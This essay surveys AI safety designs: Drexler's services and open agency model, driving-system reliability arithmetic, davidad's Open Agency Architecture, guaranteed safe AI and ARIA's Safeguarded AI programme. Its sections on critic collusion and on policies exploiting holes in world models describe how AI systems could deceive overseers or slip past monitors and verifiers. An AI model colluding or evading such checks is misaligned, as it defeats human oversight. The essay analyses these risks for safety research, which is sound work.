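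The same arithmetic can favor a small specialist model on a task with enough traffic, because a large model costs more per use. If the specialist saves a tenth of a cent per request, it recovers the extra $990,000 needed to build it after 990 million requests. A company might therefore pretrain one general model and use it to help train small ones for its busiest tasks. That would look more like Drexler's world, but the abilities would still have come from one general model.

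GPT-3 also complicated Gwern's claim that agency is the way to greater intelligence, because it acquired broad skills from a fixed collection of text without choosing any actions. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although it had only learned to predict text. A developer can therefore train a predictor and turn it into an agent afterwards, so predictors and agents are less separate than Karnofsky hoped.

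GPT-3 was not a pure case of the bitter lesson either, since it learned from what people had written. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that instead learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### Driving, and how many examples each design needs

Engineers have tried both pipelines and end-to-end networks for driving, and the end-to-end attempts go back to the late 1980s. In a pipeline, separate modules detect vehicles, find lanes, decide what to do, and control steering and speed. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration.

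Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) make a mathematical case for pipelines in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems. They grant that end-to-end training doesn't need labelled data for each module, but base their case on the number of examples needed to make failures extremely rare and to check that they are.

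Let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable probability of failure on one example. A system that fails with probability $2\epsilon$ fails twice as often as is acceptable, but testers would need $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples on average to see it fail once. With $\epsilon=10^{-9}$, that is 500 million examples. Testing a whole system therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples, and training is expected to take several orders of magnitude more.

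Now suppose that an accident happens only if $T$ safeguards all fail. For example, a camera system and a radar system might both have to miss the same car. Let $z_t$ be the failure of safeguard $t$, and let $c$ limit how much likelier each failure becomes once the earlier ones have occurred. Then

$$P(z_1\wedge\dots\wedge z_T)\;\le\;c^{\,T}\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t)$$

If three safeguards each fail about once in a million cases and $c=1.1$, the probability that all three fail is at most about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. By the paper's formulas, around 16 million examples without any failure are enough to establish the one-in-a-million rates with 95% confidence. Testing the combined system directly would take roughly $10^{18}$ examples.

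The argument depends on $c$ being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sensible reason to expect this in one case. A car directly in front is easier to detect than a car somewhere in the image, so dangerous cars shouldn't be the ones the detector misses most. But suppose that some unusual weather disables all three safeguards once in 100 million cases. It would probably not occur in 16 million tests, yet it would make an accident more than seven billion times as likely as the bound allows. Showing that no such common cause exists requires data about very rare events, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The same problem arises when a checker shares a proposer's blind spot.

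Their bound for the complete car has another gap. It adds the failure probabilities of all the modules to the probability that the car fails even though every module works. They assume this last term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But the term also covers situations for which nobody built a module, and a pipeline may be especially weak in those situations.

The argument also supports redundancy more than readable modules. Two end-to-end networks with different sensors could benefit from the same multiplication if their failures were close to independent. The case for readable modules is that engineers can inspect them for shared causes of failure instead of waiting for an accident.

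Newer theory is mixed on the related question of whether training a learner on intermediate steps helps. It concerns systems that reach an answer by applying the same rule $T$ times. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples needed doesn't depend on $T$ if the learner is trained on every step. If it is trained only on the final answer, the number can grow, at most in proportion to $T$. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the final answer is trivial to learn but the individual step takes many examples. So intermediate steps can greatly reduce the data needed, but a learner may also use extra examples to learn steps that don't affect the result.

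### What the cars run

By 2026, at least two leading companies had described designs that mix both approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model, meaning a large model that serves as the basis for several systems. Its components exchange learned vectors, and training is end-to-end, meaning that an error signal can pass back through all of them. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, so engineers can still read some intermediate results.

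Waymo (2026) says it prefers fewer models but doesn't want to merge everything into one black box, and that it has added an independent layer to its system. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't start over after a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Tesla is the usual example of the opposite choice. *Autonomous Decisions*, by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, repeats a description of Tesla's driving system as one network that turns camera input into driving decisions, without hand-written code in between. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz work for a competitor, so this isn't a neutral account. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast is exaggerated, because Waymo also trains its model end-to-end. It also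 says that EMMA, an earlier Waymo research model that went straight from camera data to a planned path, had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* describes the company's system as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Mobileye is also developing a slower layer for understanding context, separate from the fast decisions that keep the car safe. Agarwal of General Motors claims in *Compound AI* that the whole industry is converging on such mixtures. Both companies are promoting their own products, and their descriptions are too general to show how much the readable parts control.

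These designs fit Shah's forecast fairly well, since learned connections have replaced much of what engineers used to specify. But Waymo and Mobileye still see a use for structure in a task where rare mistakes can kill people. The designs suggest that services may become less divided internally over time. They don't refute Drexler's larger model, because driving is a bounded task and even a fully end-to-end car would count as one service.

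Crash records can't settle which design is safer. Axios reports that Waymo has driven 200 million driverless miles, which is enough to measure common kinds of crash, but rare kinds are harder to measure. If a fleet had one crash of a certain kind every 100 million miles on average, it would have about a 14% chance of driving 200 million miles without one. Miles driven with older software are also weaker evidence about the current version.

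*Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo has tried to show statistically that its cars are safer than human drivers. Records collected independently by regulators or insurers can be used to test such a claim, if the roads and conditions compared are similar. But it is hard to isolate the effect of the architecture from these records, because fleets differ in other ways. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz) says that Waymo relies heavily on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla uses only cameras. Fleets can also differ in where they drive and in whether a person supervises. A fair test of the architecture would need the same cars and sensors on the same roads, with only the software design changed.

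### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He concluded that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected.

Several of his forecasts had held up. Developers were using AI to improve AI without any system having to modify itself. For example, language models produced training data and feedback for other models. Language models also learned a great deal without acting in the world, which fitted his separation of learning from doing. General language models could now judge fairly well what people would object to, so they could serve as the predictive models of human approval that he had proposed.

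He had expected the services to come from specialised systems, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He pointed out that developers still specialise such models with further training and instructions, and that general ability makes this easier. He also expected the best applications to combine several models. He accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complex to be attractive, but he didn't think they had refuted it.

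His view of the danger also changed. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them, even though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable. He was less reassured by the point that intelligent systems needn't have broad goals, because a language model can act as an agent with terrible goals if someone prompts it to. Other claims remained untested, including his claim that human oversight needn't slow down fast, automated AI research.

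Drexler's favourable overall verdict is fair to what he wrote in 2019, when he told readers to focus on services rather than on how developers implement them. By that standard, one model that performs a hundred services fits his account. But some of his safety measures depended on the implementation. The toxin alarm and the removal of spare skills both assume components that can do little outside their own job, whereas a general model is easy to reuse because it can do many different jobs.

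## 2022-2023: Separate roles for proposing, criticising and acting

Earlier in 2023, Drexler had proposed a design that doesn't need components with narrow abilities. In his open agency model, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in limited steps. What he divides is the role, and a large general model can fill any role or all of them. (The similarly named Open Agency Architecture is a separate proposal by David "davidad" Dalrymple, which relies on formal specifications.)

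A translation service in the 2019 model was safe partly because it could do little except translate. The planner in an open agency may be able to do almost anything, so its overseers have to keep it safe by controlling what it is asked to do, what information it sees, what systems it can reach and who checks its work.

The idea fits how people use language models, since one prompt can produce many answers and users discard most of them. Drexler gives the small example of travel planning, where an AI suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and the AI books it. He argues that the same pattern can work for very large projects.

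### Building a factory

One of the large projects he mentions is building a factory. He doesn't work the example through, but suppose a company wants a plant that makes 10,000 water pumps a month. The work could go like this:

1. Managers write the goal as a prompt. It gives the required output, a budget of $40 million, a two-year deadline and the possible sites, and it may include drawings of an older plant as a precedent.
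2. Several models generate plans. Each plan is a document with a layout, an equipment list, a schedule, cost estimates and an explanation of the main decisions.
3. Critics receive the plans without being told which model wrote them. One checks the costs, another simulates the production line, and a third looks for dangers to workers and neighbours. Each returns a list of objections that points to specific parts of the plan.
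4. Managers read the best few plans together with the objections and a comparison of costs and risks. They choose one, and record which version they approved and on what conditions.
5. Executors receive work orders. One may spend up to $6 million on equipment from approved suppliers before June, and another books contractors. They return contracts, receipts and delivery records.
6. Monitors, which are separate from the executors, compare these records and measurements from the site with the plan. If the ground is too soft for the foundations, they send a report to the planning models. Any changes these propose go through the critics and managers again.

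Drexler accepts that models may exchange vectors people can't read while they work on a design. But the plan itself has to describe concrete actions, or the executors couldn't follow it. He adds that critics can reject plans with poor explanations. That seems sensible, although it also favours whichever planner writes the most convincing explanations, and its plans may not be the best.

Generating more plans isn't automatically safer either. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the critics can't detect and that makes the plan look better than all the others. With 10 plans, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 1%. With 1,000, it is about 63%, and a flawed plan will probably be chosen. A developer who generates more plans therefore also needs better critics.

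### Why not let one system do everything?

Drexler grants that unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic for tasks such as driving cars and playing board games, which have fast decision cycles and which individual humans also do. But building a factory or developing a new drug requires many skills, coordinated over months or years, and human organisations already separate the people who manage such projects from the people who audit them. He thinks merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have drawbacks and would only appear to make the system simpler.

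A month later, he used the broader term "role architectures" for systems in which AI models play separate roles, and argued that adding roles would take few extra resources. Similar roles may need only different prompts. If a role needs further training, many copies can use the same training, and repeated cross-checks take computing time rather than paid staff time. He also argued that this approach was compatible with the bitter lesson, which he took to be about how developers build and train models. A model with a simple, general design can still work within a complicated procedure, writing a plan under one prompt and looking for faults under another.

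This answers one of Ngo's objections to the 2019 model, that a hundred services would each have to learn language and causal reasoning from scratch. In an open agency, they can all share one model. But the problem in his example of writing a comment remains. A critic that reads only the finished plan misses much of what the planner considered, and the managers see even less. Passing on more of the planner's reasoning would help the critic and managers understand the plan, but it could also lead the critic to repeat the planner's mistakes, so an independent check requires some loss of context.

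The other drawback is the time that review takes. A week's delay matters little in a two-year building project but a lot during a cyberattack. Drexler had already accepted in 2019 that AI would make some fast tactical decisions in defence. If stopping a hostile AI also requires fast decisions, his exception for unitary agents covers one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Four safety problems compared

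Drexler compares unitary agents with open agencies on corrigibility, interpretability, power-seeking and alignment.

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent may resist a new goal because accepting it would interfere with its current goal. A planning model receives its goal in a prompt, so people can change the goal by writing a different prompt. This argument is convincing for a model that starts each job from the same saved state and remembers nothing afterward. Drexler recommends using models this way where possible, and points out that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. But a two-year project needs some memory, which he suggests storing as descriptions that people can audit. He admits that this may involve a trade-off between safety and capability.

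An agent may keep its plan inside its network, whereas an open agency has to write the plan down, so managers can examine what they are approving. They still can't see why the planner preferred that plan, so this is functional transparency, which doesn't require internal interpretability.

Open-ended goals can give an agent a reason to gain power in secret, while tasks in an open agency come with limits on time and money. These limits need to be enforced from outside the model, for example by giving an executor an account that holds only $6 million, because it could ignore a spending limit written in its prompt. As in the 2019 model, limits on each task don't limit the client who orders the tasks.

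Finally, people may have only one chance to give a dominant agent the right goals. In an open agency, they keep adjusting many systems, and each system only needs to do roughly what they intend most of the time. Review catches some of the errors, and small steps limit the damage from others. Like his earlier hope of learning from small failures, this works best where mistakes are visible and reversible, such as an order for the wrong machines.

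Characters simulated by language models had already threatened people they saw as enemies, so Drexler doesn't assume that the models are harmless. He considers agents built from these models opaque and unitary, and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI. He hopes that developers can train models for particular roles, and that the structure around them will limit the consequences of any remaining misalignment.

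### Would the critics collude?

The structure gives little protection if the critics help a planner hide something. Many researchers expected that several superintelligent systems would cooperate against people and so be no safer than one. Drexler disputes this in section 20 of the 2019 report. He considers "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and allows that each might have a motive to deceive. He then asks what would make it hard for them to maintain a shared lie. His main conditions are these:

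- There are many systems, and the deception fails unless all of them take part.
- The systems differ in their histories, abilities and objectives.
- Each receives the information its own task requires, and usually lacks knowledge of the general situation.
- Each handles a case from a fixed state and without memory, so systems can't build up cooperation over repeated dealings.
- Some systems have the job of exposing faults in what others propose, and do well when they succeed.

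Drexler later added that designers should limit the channels through which the systems communicate. He expects developers to want most of these conditions anyway because, for example, competing proposals improve the answers and fixed models give more stable results.

The incentives are easier to see with some notation. Let $r$ be what a critic gains by exposing a deception, $g$ what it would gain if the deception succeeded, and $s$ the probability that all the others stay silent. If a failed deception is worth nothing to the critic, silence pays only when

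$$s\,g>r$$

If there are nine other critics and each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that they all do is $s=0.9^9\approx0.39$, and the deception must be worth more than about 2.6 times the reward for exposing it. If each has a 50% chance, $s=1/512$ and the deception must be worth more than 512 times the reward. Diversity, hidden information and restricted communication all work by reducing $s$.

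The usual argument for expecting collusion is that twenty systems much smarter than people would see that they all do better by cooperating. Each could predict the others' reasoning without exchanging messages, and stay silent if it expected them to do the same. They wouldn't need to share goals, because two systems with very different goals might both prefer dividing control of the world to leaving it with humans.

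Drexler replies that systems this clever would also recognise that some of the others, including judges and competitors with opposing roles, are unlike them, and that collusion is risky. That is a reason to expect a small $s$, but it doesn't limit $g$. A system that cares only about its present task has little to gain from a conspiracy. If a system has ambitions for the whole world, $g$ could be large enough to make even a tiny chance of success worth taking. The argument therefore works best for systems that already have bounded goals, which is part of what a safety team would like to establish.

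Rewarding critics raises a similar difficulty. Developers can use rewards in training to strengthen fault-finding, but Drexler himself argues in section 18 that a trained system need not seek the reward. A critic might find faults reliably in training but later ignore them for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Relying on at least one critic being honest also creates work for whoever judges the objections. If each of ten critics wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, about 40% of good plans will attract at least one objection. Managers can't reject all of those plans, so they need to tell false alarms from valid objections. That may be very hard when both the planner and the critic understand the subject better than the managers do.

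Copies of one model are the most troublesome case. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler stressed that he was arguing only against the claim that collusion is inevitable. That claim is false if some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, even if others fail. Adam Jermyn, a commenter, replied that this standard isn't much help in choosing what to work on. He thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need careful treatment, since they give identical answers to identical inputs. In the notation above, if copies in the same situation all make the same choice, $s$ is close to 1 for any copy that stays silent, however many copies there are.

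Jermyn's point is especially relevant to an open agency because the cheapest way to build one is to use one general model for every role. Drexler thinks that further training and different prompts can make copies diverse. Different prompts alone seem a weak guarantee, since the underlying network is the same, and how far models share errors has to be measured. A safety-minded developer would probably want critics from a different model family, even if quality suffered somewhat.

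Another participant in the discussion preferred a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem and never about other minds. AI critics that look for deception have to understand it, and that skill could be used against people. But only humans would check the single AI's designs. Which risk is greater depends on how well people can judge those designs without AI help.

### Soares's dilemma

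Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised a broader objection to AI services in July 2022. He addressed it to an "imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's view. He expected that if developers divided AI into separate services, either the services would miss "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would be intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem on its own.

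This reflects Soares's expectation of a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment fails to keep up. He thinks the central problem is keeping a system aimed at what people want through that change. He sees Drexler's plan as an attempt to avoid the problem by having people and narrow services make the world safe before anyone needs to solve it.

In a comment on a passage that quotes the dilemma, Drexler replied that he does not assume intelligence must be limited. He claims that collusion, even among superintelligent systems, is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. In his open agency model, published after Soares's post, the planner can likewise be as capable as anyone knows how to build.

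This is a good answer to the objection that the parts would be too weak. The design also allows for one part being both very intelligent and misaligned, and relies on the others to keep it from doing harm, much as a bank guards against dishonest employees by letting none of them move large sums alone. The task then changes from giving a system the right goals to stopping its bad plans from getting past the critics, which may well be easier.

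But the collusion argument is about systems that can only give answers, and a factory also needs executors with accounts, tools and access to machines. A superintelligent executor with bad goals might break through its limits even if no critic stayed silent. Developers could reduce this risk by using the most capable models only for planning and weaker ones to act, which Drexler's model allows but doesn't require.

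Developers also have to train a powerful model before they can assign it a role. If the model became dangerous during training, dividing roles afterwards would be too late. Developers could add separate monitors and restrictions during training, but someone would have to design these for a system whose abilities might be changing quickly, so Soares's objection still largely applies.

He also expects competitors to build undivided systems that get out of control before the divided ones can make the world safe. Drexler again answers that defenders should use bounded systems first, in this case for engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which some AI systems plan attacks and others defend. He kept to this general position in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which says that safety will require advanced AI but that people don't have to trust it. The open agency model doesn't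 show that defenders would have enough time, and Drexler says that preventing dangerous agents may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

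## 2022-2026: Formal specifications and verified components

When a critic in Drexler's open agency finds no fault in a plan, the plan may still have one. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, wanted a stronger check, a mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within stated limits. He outlined the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) takes its name and many of its ideas from Drexler. It is meant to produce a powerful system that ends the period in which somebody could create a catastrophically dangerous AI, without causing a catastrophe itself.

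### From world model to deployment

OAA separates three activities: describing the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting. davidad cites as a precedent MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and then plans with it. But DeepMind didn't train MuZero's model to be readable, and OAA needs a model that people understand as well as they understand existing science.

To build it, language models close to human ability would write scientific knowledge as a formal model, a description precise enough for a computer to derive consequences from. Experts would review each change, much as programmers review code, and software would record who approved it. Other language models would search for events that the formal model permits but that scientists would find very surprising, since these may indicate a gap in the model.

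The next step is to find out what people would accept. AI systems help representatives of different groups express their wishes in the terms of the world model. These systems also look for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate. davidad wants a set of conditions that rules out the worst outcomes, not one that captures everything people value. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, gives his example that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you know nothing about music.

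Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, inside the world model. A simulator repeatedly searches for ways the current policy could fail. Because people's wishes conflict, training produces several policies, and a bargaining program picks a compromise. The representatives compare the likely results with what would happen otherwise and decide whether to go ahead.

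Before deployment, a program called a model checker tries to prove that the policy respects the conditions. Some uncertainties have no trustworthy probability, so davidad uses a whole set $\mathcal M$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. A policy $\pi$ passes if

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal M}P(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\delta$$

The modelled chance of harm therefore has to stay within the limit $\delta$ even under the least favourable distribution in the set.

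The approved policy runs for a limited time. It makes high-level decisions, monitors the work and delegates tasks to narrower policies with much shorter deadlines. Kolly and Segerie give the examples of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones, while davidad mentions decades for the top level. In training, the reward turns negative if a policy runs past its deadline. This gives people a shutdown timer, but not a way to shut the policy down on demand. If the policy malfunctions, they can delete it and repeat the earlier steps.

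In this design, people have to understand the world model but not the policy. davidad thinks this division is realistic because a simple world can have a very complicated best policy. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, yet the best programs play in ways that no human fully understands.

He also expects that if one of his assumptions is false, developers will find out before deployment, and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right if the model checker can't find a proof. But if the world model has an unnoticed gap, the checker may well find a proof anyway, and the failure would appear only after deployment.

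### World model, specification and verifier

The plan became a general scheme two years later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use "guaranteed safe" for any AI system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
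- The verifier establishes how far the AI system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The lowest grade for a world model is having none, and the next is a black-box simulator. Higher grades include causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verification ranges from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of failure rather than a proof that failure is impossible.

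They argue that testing alone can't provide such assurance, because testers may miss dangerous inputs that an attacker later finds. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than it supports formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on generous safety margins and tests of their materials.

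Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. A persuasive argument can get an invalid step past ordinary review, but not past this checker. In the earlier formula $P(\text{failure})=p\cdot m$, $m$ is the chance of missing a bad output. Proof checking brings $m$ close to zero for any violation that the specification and world model describe, but $m$ can still be 1 for violations they leave out.

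### A controller for one power line

A small invented example shows what such a proof involves. A power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). A battery at the far end can supply up to 20 MW, which reduces the flow through the line. Every five minutes, a neural network receives the forecast flow and decides how much the battery should supply. The engineers write down the following:

- World model: The forecast never exceeds 110 MW, and it is above 90 MW for at most two hours a day. The battery starts each day with 40 megawatt-hours. In any five-minute step, whatever happened earlier, the chance that the forecast is more than 10 MW too low is at most one in a million.
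- Specification: The chance of any overload during a day is at most one in 1,000.

For a forecast of $f$ and a battery output of $b$, the verifier has to show that the network always keeps $f-b$ at 90 MW or less, and that it leaves the battery off when the forecast is already 90 MW or less. The battery then can't run out, because two hours at 20 MW uses exactly 40 megawatt-hours. The line can overload only if the forecast is more than 10 MW too low. A day has 288 steps, so

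$$P(\text{overload})\le 288\times10^{-6}\approx0.00029$$

The controller passes, and nobody had to work out how the network makes its decisions. The proof covers every forecast the world model allows, whereas a tester could try a million forecasts and miss the one that makes the network fail. Such a proof is easy to find with one input, but much harder with the thousands that a real grid controller might have.

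The one-in-a-million figure is an upper limit, so the proof holds for a whole set of error distributions, as davidad wanted. If the engineers were confident only of a limit of five in a million, the bound would rise to 0.00144 and the controller would fail. They could fix this by keeping more of the line's capacity in reserve, but the line would then carry less power, and allowing for more uncertainty often reduces performance in this way.

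### What the proof inherits from the model

A heatwave might push the forecast to 115 MW, or an attacker might falsify it. The proof doesn't cover either case. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

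$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The battery controller's proof already allows an overload with probability $\delta=0.00029$, so the bound on the real risk becomes

$$P(\text{overload})\le\delta+1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose the world model is wrong in one step out of 100,000, or about once a year. With 288 steps in a day, the bound rises to 0.0032, more than three times the limit. To stay within the limit, the model could be wrong only about once every four years. The engineers would need more than 11 years of records without a mismatch to show this with 95% confidence. Not every mismatch causes an overload, so the actual risk may be much lower, but the engineers can no longer prove that it is.

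The safeguards for self-driving cars raised the same problem. Their failure probabilities were easy to multiply, but data on rare common causes of failure were missing. Here the uncertain number is $\epsilon$, which someone has to estimate separately because the proof does not provide it.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that looks for signs of a wrong world model while the system runs. If it finds any, a simpler backup system takes over. On the power line, the backup might disconnect some customers until engineers have dealt with the heatwave. The backup would be less useful against an attacker who also falsified the monitor's readings.

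They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period and verifying it again before each renewal. Short periods make the proof easier and give engineers a chance to correct the model, but the risk still adds up. A daily overload risk of 0.00029 amounts to about 10% over a year.

The specification can also leave out something important. If the controller could disconnect customers as well, it could meet this specification by blacking out the town. The engineers would need to add a requirement to keep the power on, and then consider hospitals, neighbouring lines and anything else the controller could affect.

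### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. It recommends spending the effort directly on working out what could go wrong. In the power line example, the proof took a few lines, but the evidence for the model could take a decade to gather.

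OAA needs a far larger model. Kolly and Segerie expect it to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, at many scales, because no computer could simulate even one room molecule by molecule. They don't know how much of the biosphere and human society it would have to include. davidad agrees that building it would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but thinks it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Language models would write much of the model, which could leave out some advanced physics because a policy that passed the check would avoid experiments whose effects the model couldn't predict.

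A commenter on their post found the cost estimate very implausible, and doubted that anyone could use this approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The factory is a fair test because it is an ordinary goal by the plan's standards, but its world model would still need to include workers, suppliers and neighbours as well as machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, an AI that could carry out a complicated plan to take control would have to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough model must be too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

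The second reply is weaker than it seems. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read, which wouldn't meet OAA's requirements. The third reply is right that every approach relies on assumptions, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it easy to test, as the 11 years of records show.

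People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do, and requiring the safety proof to hold across the whole range. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the system can prove safe. A household robot that has to be safe even if someone dives under its wheels may have to move very slowly.

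### Putting harm into a formula

Some specifications are fairly easy to write. Engineers can define a collision between cars without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so they can specify safety for the whole car even if they can't specify its vision component. They can also clearly specify a DNA synthesiser that blocks a fixed list of pathogens, but not one that blocks everything harmful, because harm depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

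General assistants are harder still. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

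davidad's answer is to ask for less. He wants conditions that limit the most important harms and protect a basic standard of living, and he compares them with laws, which have reduced harm without defining a good life. One approach is to protect boundaries, such as the boundary around a person's body. This could rule out violence and pandemics. It probably couldn't direct an AI to cure cancer, since cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it.

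Kolly and Segerie worry that such partial conditions, which might be enough for a few weeks, would be risky over decades. Their worry seems justified, because a system that changes the world for decades will create situations that the conditions' writers did not foresee.

### Speed, and the central problem

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) depends on AI that is nearly as capable as the AI it is supposed to guard against. Kolly and Segerie estimate that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while others completed the work. Methods for verifying neural networks could handle about 100 neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But model checking for policies trained by reinforcement learning was still limited to simple environments.

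Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work has to be done only once. Once good specifications and verification tools exist, checking each new AI system should take much less work. In 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, with davidad as a co-author, proposed starting with small applications such as participatory budgeting and electricity grids. They thought laboratories would need to see that the approach was feasible before accepting the delay. But the prototypes were slow to appear. In a later review of the post, one of its two authors gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending more such plans to policymakers.

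davidad also answered Soares's objection that dividing an AI into services avoids the central problem. In OAA, he wrote, the component with general intelligence is the planner, and formal specifications direct it at the right goal. But he accepted the charge if the central problem is to build a system that humanity could defer to forever. He regards OAA as a temporary measure, because he fears that AGI will arrive before anyone has solved that larger problem.

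A commenter thought davidad had made the central problem too ambitious, and that it was enough to ask for a system that gains knowledge people lack, uses it for some impressive task and doesn't kill anyone. The commenter expected this problem to arise as soon as AI started building the world model. davidad replied that this stage would mostly organise existing science, and that the new ideas would come from engineering, in the planning stage.

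His reply still leaves a danger in the search for a policy. Another commenter pointed out that any system able to find the policy also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. It might find a policy that satisfies every condition by exploiting a hole in the world model, and the verifier can't detect this because it takes the world model as given. To guard against this, davidad would look for holes beforehand and use a set of models broad enough that at least one of them reveals the exploit. A small prototype could help show whether any usable policy can pass such a demanding test.

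### ARIA's programme changes course

davidad got the chance to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. His programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

The original programme had three technical areas. Mathematicians and programmers would create tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that used those tools. Other teams would apply the results to electricity networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme centred on a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a verified guarantee. ARIA hoped that working examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

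In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning area, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams. General frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities "by default". He pointed out that the last four or five frontier models had also exceeded expectations in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Those tests covered software work, so they only indirectly support his forecast about formal proofs.

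ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as electricity networks and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. ARIA says that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives much less protection if people can use an equally capable model without it.

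Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director, and davidad became a technical adviser. Her *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's second thesis, moves the £18 million to the tools. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with software that resists attack.

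The new tools are for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. They include a common mathematical language for different kinds of model and a database that can reject theorems that lack a valid proof. For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, AI can search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number always falls until the system reaches a safe state, the system is stable. An AI can learn a candidate function by trial and error, and a small trusted program can then check it.

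As agents take over writing the proofs, people's main job becomes checking the specifications and assumptions. Ammann is funding interfaces that show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also plans research on how the people affected should help decide which risks are acceptable.

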